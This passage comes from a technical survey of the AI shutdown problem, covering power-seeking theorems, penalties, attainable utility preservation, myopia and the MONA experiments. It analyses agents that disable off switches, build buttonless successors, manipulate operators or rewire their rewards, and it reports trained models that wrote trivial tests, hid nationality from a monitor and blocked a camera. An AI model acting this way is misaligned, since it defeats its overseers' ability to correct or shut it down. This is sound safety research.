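Turner later compared domains in an environment where the agent flips pixels on a screen. A version with four pixels and three steps is small enough to check by hand. All the pixels start white. At each step the agent flips one of them and sees the new image, which also shows whether the agent is alive. If it flips pixel 1 first, it dies. It can still give commands, but they have no effect, so the image never changes again. Flipping pixel 2 first leaves it alive.

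A utility function over observation histories has only one possible history to score after pixel 1. After pixel 2, the agent has four choices at each of the two remaining steps, and each choice produces a different image, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible histories. At least 16/17 of the variants therefore favour pixel 2 or are indifferent.

If the function scores only the final image, many of those 16 histories count as the same. When the last two flips hit the same pixel, they cancel out and leave only pixel 2 black. When they hit different pixels, their order doesn't matter, and the six possible pairs give six different images. A living agent can therefore reach 7 final images and a dead one only 1, which gives a bound of 7/8. Without the sign that the agent is alive, one of those 7 images would be the same as the dead agent's, because a living agent can also finish with only pixel 1 black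 by flipping pixels 2, 1 and 2.

If the function scores actions together with observations, a dead agent's commands count even though they have no effect. A dead agent can give 4 × 4 = 16 different sequences of commands, as many as a living agent can. If we pair the two sets of histories and swap their values, every variant that strictly favours pixel 2 yields another that strictly favours pixel 1.

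| What the function scores | Possibilities after pixel 1 | Possibilities after pixel 2 | Variants that favour pixel 2 or are indifferent | Turner's rating of the tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 | Strong |
| Final images | 1 | 7 | At least 7/8 | Moderate |
| Action-observation histories | 16 | 16 | No tendency either way | Nonexistent |

Turner's middle rating covers rewards on states in general. If the last image stays on the screen forever, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future has the same incentives as one that scores final images.

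The gap between the top two rows grows with the length of the task. Each extra step multiplies the number of observation histories by four, but the number of final images never exceeds 8. Every flip switches the number of black pixels between odd and even, so half of the 16 possible images are unreachable at any given step. With 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, a harmless first flip leaves 10¹⁹⁶ possible observation histories. Turner concluded that giving a powerful agent a random utility over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving it a random reward function on states.

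The same reasoning applies to a partial loss of control. If the first flip left the agent with only two pixels to choose from, it would have 2 × 2 = 4 observation histories ahead of it instead of 16. Four separate copies of the smaller set fit into the larger one, so at least 4/5 of the variants would favour keeping all the pixels or be indifferent.

For action-observation histories, "nonexistent" describes a comparison between one fatal flip and one harmless flip, but the agent has three harmless flips to choose from. If all histories have different values, three-quarters of the variants make survival optimal, because three of the four commands are safe. With three fatal commands and one safe one, three-quarters would favour death. Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar reversal in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five actions. If only one of them avoids death,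 most functions that score the first action itself favour one of the four fatal actions, while most reward functions on states favour the one that keeps the player alive.

The last row also depends on the convention that a dead agent keeps giving commands, though a machine that is really off gives none. If the history recorded this absence of commands, pixel 1 would leave only one action-observation history, compared with 16, and the bound of 16/17 would return. The tendency therefore disappears only if the utility function can distinguish between things the agent "does" while it is off.

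Even within one domain, the bound depends on how freely the reward function can vary. Turner and Tadepalli consider whether a player of *Montezuma's Revenge* will leave the first room. If the reward function can give any number to any final screen, the screens that require leaving the room vastly outnumber the rest, so the bound is close to 1. They then consider a reward that adds up fixed positive values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, and the player must leave to get any of the other three items, so the bound falls to 3/4. The rewards people write in practice resemble the second kind far more than the first.

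### When every behaviour is optimal for something

Scoring actions removes the general tendency to stay on, along with nearly everything else one could predict about the agent. For any rule of behaviour, a utility function can assign 1 to every action-observation history in which the agent follows the rule throughout and 0 to every other history, which makes following the rule optimal. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, gave the example of a robot that only twitches, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches.

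In the button example, a utility function that assigns 1 only to histories beginning with Press makes the machine turn itself off, and similar functions make Work or Disable optimal. So we cannot predict how an agent will treat its off switch if we know only that it maximises some utility function over action-observation histories.

A utility function over whole histories can make a chosen behaviour the only optimal one, whereas a constant utility function makes every behaviour optimal only because they all tie. Utilities over observation histories alone are almost as flexible. In the pixel environment, the images reveal every flip a living agent makes, so for any sequence of these flips, and for death, some utility over observation histories makes it the unique optimum. The theorems allow goals that favour being off, but bound how common they are within a given set. That bound no longer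 applies once useless commands count as differences between histories, because goals that favour staying on then no longer outnumber those that favour being off.

Decision theorists know a version of this problem. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when there is only one. The guest's choices look inconsistent if the outcomes are "an apple" and "nothing", but they make sense if "taking the last apple" is a separate outcome. Yet if any difference in how someone came by an outcome can make it a new outcome, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

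In ethics, *consequentialising* means writing a moral rule as a ranking of outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie, even to prevent other people's lies, can be described as ranking outcomes in which they have lied below all others. The ranking doesn't help them decide what to do, because one has to know the rule before writing the ranking. Utilities over action-observation histories have the same weakness when used to explain an agent's behaviour. They are more useful as specifications, since a designer who already knows which actions to reward or penalise can write a utility function that does so.

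### Turning one domain into another

In an online exchange with Turner, a reader objected that the result depends on how one describes the state. A log that records the agent's actions and affects nothing else could be added to any environment. In the pixel environment, the final state would then consist of an image and a list of commands, so a dead agent could reach 16 final states instead of 1, and a living one 16 instead of 7. The pixels would behave as before, but the tendency to survive would disappear. The reader found it implausible that a log could do this, and gave the example of a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. A capable enough chatbot might gain from taking control of computers and preventing interference, whether or not the environment recorded its messages.

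Turner replied that the description of states and actions determines which reward functions one can express, and that a theory of what most reward functions favour ought to reflect this. With the log in place, most functions reward particular strings of text for their own sake. Turner argued that if nothing in the world can stop the agent from producing text, these functions give it no general reason to prefer strings that lead to control. The reader answered that the relevant goals are those people are likely to meet in a real system, not all the goals one could write down.

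Both points are correct, because they concern different sets of goals. The log does not change the incentives of any agent whose utility depends only on the image and on whether the agent is alive. At least 7/8 of these utility functions still favour pixel 2 or are indifferent. But the log also adds many functions that depend on the commands themselves, and these far outnumber the others. A log of past images would instead raise the bound from 7/8 to 16/17, because it would turn a score for the final state into a score for the observation history. The choice of domain in these theorems is therefore an assumption about which differences matter to the agent, and it cannot be derived from the mathematics.

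Designers sometimes need to add records of the past, since a reward given step by step cannot express every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues consider three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. For each, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markovian reward can express. They also give efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

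One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose a Markovian reward made "always north" and "always east" both optimal from every square. Then north and east would both be optimal moves in every square, because the best move from a square doesn't depend on how the robot got there. A robot that went north in some squares and east in others would also be optimal, which the task forbids. Adding the direction of the first move to the state solves the problem. For preferences over histories, Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom sets the limit on what a Markovian reward can express.

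These limits affect shutdown when the right response to a button depends on earlier events, such as whether the agent talked the operator out of pressing it. A Markovian reward can reflect this only if the state records the conversation.

### From most functions to likely agents

The theorems give a share of variants, not the probability that a real agent will resist shutdown, as Turner and colleagues point out. Their comparison counts every variant equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others, and designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues expect specifying a good one to be difficult, but they say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

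The argument depends heavily on giving every function equal weight. Suppose instead that each extra bit needed to describe a function halves its weight. Picking out one of n swaps takes about log₂ n bits, so the n variants that favour survival would together weigh about as much as the single variant that favours death. They would weigh less if they needed any further bits, such as to describe the environment in which the swap has to work. In a discussion of the pixel result, one defender of the theorem argued that it would still hold under such a weighting, then withdrew the claim for this reason. Simple goals may well favour staying on, as "make items" does, but the proof by swapping does not establish this.

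The most detailed philosophical criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Thorstad argues in part that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other values count against it. The argument that AI will cause a catastrophe depends on agents wanting power so much that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad also objects that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture a link to taking resources from others. This objection has less force for the shutdown problem, where avoiding shutdown is the behaviour at issue.

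Thorstad's objection to the swaps themselves applies directly to shutdown. An agent maximises its own values, not variants of them, so facts about the variants are not enough to predict how it will behave. Thorstad considers the reply that an agent with shutdown-seeking values is lucky to have them, because it could easily have had others. The counterexample is a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values makes robbery the better choice, but a decent person did not come close to having the swapped values. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, three-quarters of the variants favour a crime, but the person is no more likely to commit one.

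This is a good reason not to read 16/17 as a probability. But the analogy assumes that the agent has learned its values about as reliably as a decent person has, and researchers dispute whether training can achieve that. The button example also gives a reason to worry about shutdown that doesn't depend on the count. The machine in it has a single, ordinary goal, and it disables its button whatever variants of that goal would favour.

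Another of Thorstad's arguments replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorems accept this conclusion, the danger is easy to remedy, because developers can build a Dreamland and tell their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike, they give up the assumption behind the theorems' count of reward functions, which is that any state could have had any other state's value.

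The second reply is better. A machine that values items would get none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland contained, so it would have the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being off. But the reply has the drawback that Thorstad describes. If an agent may treat a thousand sheep-counting states as one, it may also treat many of the states it could reach by staying on as one, and we can then no longer infer much about its behaviour from the count of endings. The pixel environment has the same weakness, since the gap between 16/17 and 7/8 depends entirely on whether two routes to the same image count as different.

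Thorstad also draws on the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who asks what follows from assuming very little about what a superintelligent agent desires. In Thorstad's summary, Gallow agrees that such agents may tend to keep their options open, but finds that few other goals are useful to agents in general. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires further assumptions about what they want.

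Turner has since adopted a similar view of the importance of the agent's actual goals. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions that a trained system might represent internally, over the concepts it uses to plan, but not about optimal policies for the reward function used in training. To apply the count to such a system, researchers would have to find out which outcomes the system distinguishes when it plans.

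## Rewards and penalties attached to actions

A designer who knows which actions count as resisting shutdown can penalise them directly. In the button example, a reward on state-action pairs can subtract c when the machine chooses Disable. Disable is then worth 3 − c, while Work is still worth 2.5 and Press 0, so the machine chooses Work if c is above 0.5. The penalty has no upper limit because raising it does not make Press more attractive, whereas too high a reward for being off made the machine press its own button.

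The necessary size of c depends on the length of the task. With T steps, Work is worth 1 + (T − 1)/2 and Disable is worth T − 1 − c, so c must exceed (T − 3)/2. At T = 103, c must exceed 50, and a penalty that worked for four steps is far too small. Discounting limits the necessary penalty. If the task never ends and γ is 0.99, any c above 48.5 is enough.

The penalty described earlier for each step with a non-working button avoids this problem because its total grows with the length of the task. At 1/2 per step, the penalty ensures that Disable is never the best action, however long the task lasts. The size of a penalty is therefore fairly easy to get right, but specifying everything it should cover is much harder.

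### The same effect under another description

Suppose the machine has one more action at step 1, *Build*, which makes no item but produces a second machine without a button. There is only enough material for one item per step, so the second machine increases output only if the first is shut down. If the reward counts items whichever machine makes them, Build is worth 3, half an item more than Work. A penalty on Disable doesn't apply to Build, and neither does a penalty for a button that doesn't work, because the original button still works.

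Soares and colleagues considered penalties for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without buttons, and rejected the whole approach. In their argument, an agent maximises U but believes its programmers meant it to maximise something else, U\*. The agent benefits if the programmers think U and U\* are the same. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that benefit, so the agent has a reason to look for ways of influencing the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider this search a design error, even if the programmers expect it to fail. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread.

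One of their theorems shows how a penalty enters the agent's calculation. Take a default action and a manipulative one that costs the agent χ in task utility but raises the probability of no press by δ. Let q be the probability of no press under the default action, v the task utility of the manipulative action if nobody presses, and h the utility of being shut down. The agent prefers manipulation when

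δ(v − h) > qχ.

A penalty of c raises χ by c and lowers v by c. In the button example, δ = q = 1/2, v = 3 − c, h = 1 and χ = 1 + c, and the inequality again gives c < 0.5. For any fixed penalty, resistance is worthwhile if h is low enough.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* generalises the objection. If X is the best action by some criterion and designers add a penalty that excludes X, the next-best action may be a very similar X′ that avoids the penalty. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the real example of Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which generated strategies for a naval wargame. Rule changes served as patches, and several times the program found a similar strategy that was still legal.

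The objection assumes that the agent cares about what happens after the present step and foresees that shutdown would interfere with what it cares about. It also assumes that the agent has an unpenalized action with the same effect as the penalized one, and is capable enough to find it. Soares and colleagues accept that simple agents without such options are easy to shut down. A penalty on one action works when the list of possible actions is short and fully known, as in the original button example.

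The domain of the task reward also matters. If the machine earns 1 for each "make" command it gives itself, it earns nothing for items from a second machine, so it has no reason to choose Build. It would still have a reason to protect its own ability to give commands.

One possible answer is for the AI to learn from examples of patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI that has seen enough specific prohibitions could infer quite different ones, such as a prohibition on imprisoning small children. It leaves open whether there could be enough examples, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate people instead.

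Another answer is that the motive to resist shutdown need not survive training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with the argument that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown plausibly makes corrigibility a stable result. Soares and colleagues assume that the penalty is a term in the utility function of an agent that otherwise wants to resist. A penalty applied during training could instead change what the agent wants. Their argument does not settle whether it would, which is an empirical question.

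### A negative result about single rewards

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the penalties but ranks them above the task. The design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has five separate utility terms, weighted so that no amount of task reward can make up for a failure to defer to people.

The paper motivates this design with a proposition about agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. It concerns environments with three special features:

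- The action OFF leads to a permanent state with a reward of 0.
- The action REWIRE replaces all subsequent rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic in people's eyes but have positive rewards.

The proposition states that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every such environment. Four of the criteria match Thornley's three conditions, since they prohibit preventing a button press and causing one as separate criteria. The fifth requires any successors to obey shutdown commands too. In the proof, the agent refuses OFF for the reason given earlier and takes REWIRE whenever it can. In some environments, it also passes through a catastrophe to reach a valuable resource.

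The conclusion depends heavily on these features. The reward of 0 for being off is only a convention, but this part of the result doesn't really depend on it, because no other fixed value suits every environment either, as the example of the machine with varying productivity showed.

REWIRE is a stronger assumption. In the proof, the new constant reward applies from the step on which the agent rewires itself, so the agent never incurs a penalty for rewiring. If the ordinary reward still applied on that step, a large enough penalty could deter the agent. For example, if the largest ordinary reward is 1, the constant is 2.1 and γ is 0.9, the rewards after the rewiring step are worth 18.9. An agent that earns 1 on every step gets 10, so a penalty above 8.9 would stop it from rewiring. The proof also assumes that the agent judges the result by the rewards it will receive rather than by its present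 reward function, a distinction covered in the later section on reward tampering.

The catastrophe case requires an environment in which REWIRE is unavailable. The resource beyond the catastrophe gives half as much reward as rewiring, so an agent that could rewire itself would do so instead.

### Five ranked terms

Nayebi's positive results use a version of the off-switch game (covered in a later section) in which the assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation. The assistant can wait for approval of a planned action, bypass the switch and act at once, or turn itself off. It can also send a message. The weights below are one choice that satisfies the theorem when task utility lies between −4 and 4 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.1.

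| Term | What it scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or turning itself off | 200 |
| Switch access | Minus the change in the predicted chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing | 120 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 110 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores, compared with doing nothing | 100 |
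| Task | Ordinary usefulness | 1 |

Let α₁ to α₅ be the weights in order, B the bound on task utility and m the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The weights must decrease down the list and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/m.

The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts without approval or turns itself off, and replaces those actions with waiting. Even if every other term takes its worst value, the total rises by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ for each unit of probability moved to waiting. With the weights in the table, this lower bound is 72. Similar replacements rule out lies and avoidable impact. Every optimal policy therefore waits, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and pursues the task only within those limits.

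Fixing a bound on task utility in advance addresses the problem of a penalty that is too small. If the bound rose from 4 to 400, α₄ would have to exceed 8,000. The deference term also partly answers Soares and colleagues, because it rewards one permitted move instead of listing forbidden ones, so the assistant gains nothing by finding a new way to act without approval.

However, some of the safety comes from the rules of the game. The proof that the switch keeps working assumes that waiting never disables it, and does not use the weight on switch access. In a richer environment, the operator might approve an action without noticing that it would damage the switch.

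The assistant may also choose among true messages, and it picks the one with the highest expected task utility given how the human will respond. It could therefore steer the human's decision by mentioning some facts and leaving out others. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block truthful but misleading statements that would lead to irreversible outcomes, and how well this works depends on the quality of the auxiliary scores.

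The result holds whether or not the human decides well, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that it doesn't require the assistant to be uncertain about human preferences. But a corrigible assistant isn't necessarily useful. Nayebi gives an example in which acting is worth −2, being off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The assistant waits, gets approval and takes the harmful action. To guarantee a benefit on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human turns the assistant off whenever acting looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown has an expected value of at least 0.

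### Errors and longer tasks

A second theorem allows for imperfect learning and planning. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best expected total by 0.1 and its utility terms are exact, the weights in the table limit the probability of a safety failure to about 5%. Errors in the utility terms are more serious because the weights multiply them. An error of 0.01 in the deference term becomes an error of 2 in the total, and the bound on the failure probability rises above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Multiplying all the safety weights by the same factor enlarges these errors along with the margins.

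The theorem also requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A learned score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in rare cases, and an agent that searches for high scores may find those cases. This is a form of the search that Soares and colleagues warned about. Nayebi acknowledges in an earlier version of the paper that the risk of reward hacking comes to depend on the quality of the evaluation.

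A third theorem covers tasks with many steps, but only for agents that barely look ahead. The gain from correcting one step has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M bounds the size of the reward on any step, because later steps could otherwise cancel it. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discounts below 1/3 when m is 1. The true limit is lower because the weights have to stay in order, and together they make M more than 4.5α₄, while the margin for impact is less than α₄. The condition therefore fails at every discount of 1/10 or more. For larger discounts, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But a cap on the total reward per step also limits what the agent can gain by correcting that step, so the proof still fails when γ is 1/2 or more.

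In the button example, a machine that looks further ahead can gain by disabling the button. Suppose the machine earns 200 on each step that it waits for approval, but no deference reward once it is off. With n steps left after the first, no discounting and a press probability of 1/2, waiting earns 200 + 100n on average. If the machine disables the button without approval, it receives −200 at step 1 and loses at most another 220 in penalties for switch access and impact. It can then collect 200n by waiting for approval at every remaining step, even though the button no longer works. Disabling the button therefore earns more once n reaches 7. Continuing the deference reward after shutdown would remove this incentive, but it would again require choosing the right value for being off.

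Nayebi defines the only action that creates a new agent as one that gives it the same five terms and weights, so the theorem doesn't cover a machine that can write a different program and run it. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

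Nayebi calls the ranking *lexicographic*, though the word usually means something stricter. A strictly lexicographic agent compares two options on the most important term and looks at the next term only if they tie. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that shutdown commands need this kind of priority. Such preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility, so no finite weights can represent them in general. They need no bound on task utility, but in practice the agent must choose whichever option makes obedience even slightly more probable, regardless of the effect on the task.

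Nayebi's total, by contrast, is an ordinary sum and still gives a single number at each step. The proof of the negative result implies that the agent would choose an action like REWIRE if it replaced this number with a number more than twice as large. The negative result does not apply to the positive theorems because their game contains no such action.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can achieve

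Nayebi's low-impact term adapts *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed as a way to limit side effects. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which need not describe what people want. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return that the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with the best return after doing nothing, written ∅:

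R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting reward is defined on state-action pairs, but the Q-values it uses depend on everything that could happen later. If an operator becomes more likely to press the button, the reward for disabling it changes too. A fixed reward on final states cannot change this way, which caused the problem in Turner's correction environment.

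In the button example, suppose a single auxiliary goal would earn 1 on each step the machine spent pursuing it, and the operator is just as likely to press the button if the machine works at step 1 as if it stands idle. The penalties, before multiplying by λ, are as follows.

| Probability of a press | Work | Disable | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

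If the machine is certain to be shut down when it does nothing, disabling the button gives it three extra steps, and the penalty applies to Disable. If nobody is going to press the button, the penalty applies to Press instead. With λ = 1, Work scores exactly one item more than Disable, whatever the press probability or task length.

The penalty needs the absolute value because disabling the button increases what the machine can achieve, which a penalty on decreases alone would miss. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, says more broadly that penalising change in both directions helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. It also describes a common way of scaling the penalty, dividing it by the total attainable after doing nothing. In the button example with a press probability of 1/2, this makes the penalty on Disable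 equal to λ for a task of any length, so λ has to exceed (T − 3)/2, like the fixed penalty c.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in a small grid environment called Correction, where the agent is turned off after two steps unless it disables the off switch. The agent with the AUP penalty allowed the shutdown. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also reports cautious behaviour that preserves options in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, though those results concern side effects more than shutdown.

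AUP encourages the machine to accept shutdown only if doing nothing would lead to shutdown almost at once. Suppose the operator is certain to press the button before step 3 instead of before step 2, and the machine can disable it at either of the first two steps. If the machine did nothing at step 1, it could still disable the button at step 2 in pursuit of the auxiliary goal, losing only one step compared with disabling it immediately. The penalty for disabling it at step 1 is therefore just λ. In a task of ten steps with λ = 1, the machine gets 8 by disabling the button at step 1 and 2 by accepting shutdown. The penalty for disabling the button would be much higher at step 2, but by then the machine has already disabled it.

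*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how an agent can undermine AUP, too, by building a successor. AUP's penalty measures what the original agent could achieve through its own actions. The successor can gain power while keeping those measurements close to what they would have been if the original had done nothing.

One suggested remedy is to use the task reward as the auxiliary reward, since a successor that makes more items raises the number attainable. In the button example, however, Work also raises this number, from 1.5 to 2.5. If λ is below 1, the penalty shrinks the gains from Work and Disable in the same proportion, and the machine still prefers Disable. If λ is above 1, it prefers to do nothing. Leaving the item made at step 1 out of the comparison would remove the penalty on Work, but the designers would then have to decide which gains count as doing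 the task and which count as gaining power.

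## Myopic agents: rewards that count only the present step or episode

By disabling the button, the machine loses an item at step 1 and gains reward only at steps 2 to 4. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards lacks this motive to disable the button, and its designers don't have to list every action that counts as resisting shutdown. Such an agent is *myopic* in one of two senses. A per-step myopic agent has a discount of 0 and chooses each action only for the present step's reward. A per-episode myopic agent counts all the rewards of the current episode, a fixed stretch of steps such as one game or one working day, and ignores everything after it.

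### How far ahead the machine must look

With a discount of γ, Work is worth 1 + (γ + γ² + γ³)/2, because the machine makes the first item for certain and has an even chance of making the other three. Disable is worth γ + γ² + γ³. The machine therefore disables the button when

γ + γ² + γ³ > 2,

which holds for γ above about 0.81.

| Discount | Work | Disable | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Work |
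| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.88 | Work |
| 0.8 | 1.98 | 1.95 | Work |
| 0.9 | 2.22 | 2.44 | Disable |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Disable |

Longer tasks lower the threshold, but even in a task that never ends it is 2/3, or 1/2 if the operator is certain to press the button. The threshold falls much further if the machine loses less by disabling the button. If it lost a tenth of an item instead of a whole one, the machine in the four-step task would disable the button at any discount above about 0.17. Only a discount of 0 makes the later items irrelevant however small the loss.

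With a discount factor of 0, Work is worth 1 and both Disable and Press are worth 0. The value of being off no longer affects the choice, since the machine cannot be off before step 2, so the designers no longer have to find a safe range for that value. The machine also loses its incentive to build a second machine without a button or to talk the operator out of a press, because the rewards from both come later.

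But suppose that checking the button takes up part of each step, and a machine that disables it makes 1.1 items at step 1. At a discount of 0, Disable now earns 0.1 more than Work, so the myopic machine disables the button. It does this only to make more items immediately, since staying on has no value to it. Myopia removes the instrumental incentive to resist shutdown, but not any immediate reward for resisting. *Open Problems in Myopia* notes more generally that an agent can be myopic about many different goals, and that its safety depends on which one. The incentive that remains in this example is easier to remove, because any penalty above 0.1 on Disable is enough for a task of any length, whereas the penalty for a far-sighted machine had to grow with the task.

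### Horizon and domain

Making the machine myopic does not change what the reward function scores. The machine still gets 1 per item, and only the weight on later items is different. A utility function over whole histories that counted only the item made at step 1 would have a different effect. The machine would work at step 1 and be indifferent afterward, whereas a myopic machine has a new objective at every step.

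The reward function's domain still matters to a myopic agent. If the reward depends only on the final stock, all three actions at step 1 are worth 0 to a per-step myopic machine, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Per-step myopia is useful only with a reward that arrives at every step.

For a per-episode myopic agent, the length of the episode takes the place of the discount. Suppose the machine counts all items equally until the episode ends. If the episode covers steps 1 and 2, Work is worth 1.5 and Disable is worth 1, so the machine works. If it covers three steps, both are worth 2. If it covers all four, the machine disables the button as before. If the operator waited until after step 4 to press the button, the machine would lose nothing it counts, so it would have no reason to interfere. Per-episode myopia therefore makes an agent indifferent to shutdown between episodes,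 but not during one.

This protection works only if the agent cannot increase its reward within the episode by affecting the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes Boxed Myopic AI, a design that covers the computer's physical surroundings and includes plans for the box. The paper proves a safety result for this design and also proves that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as a human would.

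### Approval in place of foresight

A per-step myopic machine also neglects useful preparation. It would never spend step 1 sharpening a tool, even if that let it make 2 items per step afterwards. Paul Christiano proposed letting a person supply the foresight. In an *approval-directed* design, described in *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that its human operator would consider best upon reflection. The operator may approve of sharpening the tool because of the items it will help make later, but the agent looks only for the action with the highest approval now. This design avoids the need to write down a utility function for the agent to maximise, though a formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

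Approval is a reward on state-action pairs, even when the operator bases it on consequences years away. The agent does not count later approval, so it has no reason to put itself in a position to earn it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest total

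r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the ordinary reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high reward at the end of an episode also reinforces the earlier actions that led to it. MONA cuts this link, so an early action gets credit for its future effects only if the overseer gives it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove how this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has an instrumental incentive to control something if a path runs from its action through that thing to a reward it is maximising. Such paths run through every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but only through the immediate result of the action and the two scores for it for a MONA agent. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval score, for example by making a bad action look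 good.

The method therefore targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return in an unwanted way through several steps that work only in combination. It does not prevent a single unwanted action that the overseer scores too highly.

### The three MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both the same scores at each step. The only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

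In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) includes a typical example from Lindner, one of the researchers, in which the test checks that an empty list gives zero and the program always returns zero. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on good held-out tests.

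Trivial tests are just as correct as thorough ones, so it is not obvious why MONA avoided them. Lindner told Filan that the rating model probably also rated thorough tests somewhat higher, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result may therefore depend partly on the rater applying good criteria beyond its instructions. Lindner considers this realistic, because a human rater would also find ten near-identical tests odd.

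The second environment involved loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the right answer matched nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced scores higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not. MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

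*Camera Dropbox*, the third environment, is the closest to the shutdown problem. An agent on a grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent should push in one box, but it can use a box to block the camera and keep the episode going long enough to score twice. Blocking the camera, like disabling the button, earns nothing at the time but lets the agent earn more reward later by preventing the episode from ending.

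In a version that trained a small neural network, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath (2026) obtained these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the data released with the original work, so they confirm the published result but do not independently replicate it.

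Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised in Camera Dropbox. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the approval scores were noisy, an agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. In a small example the researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

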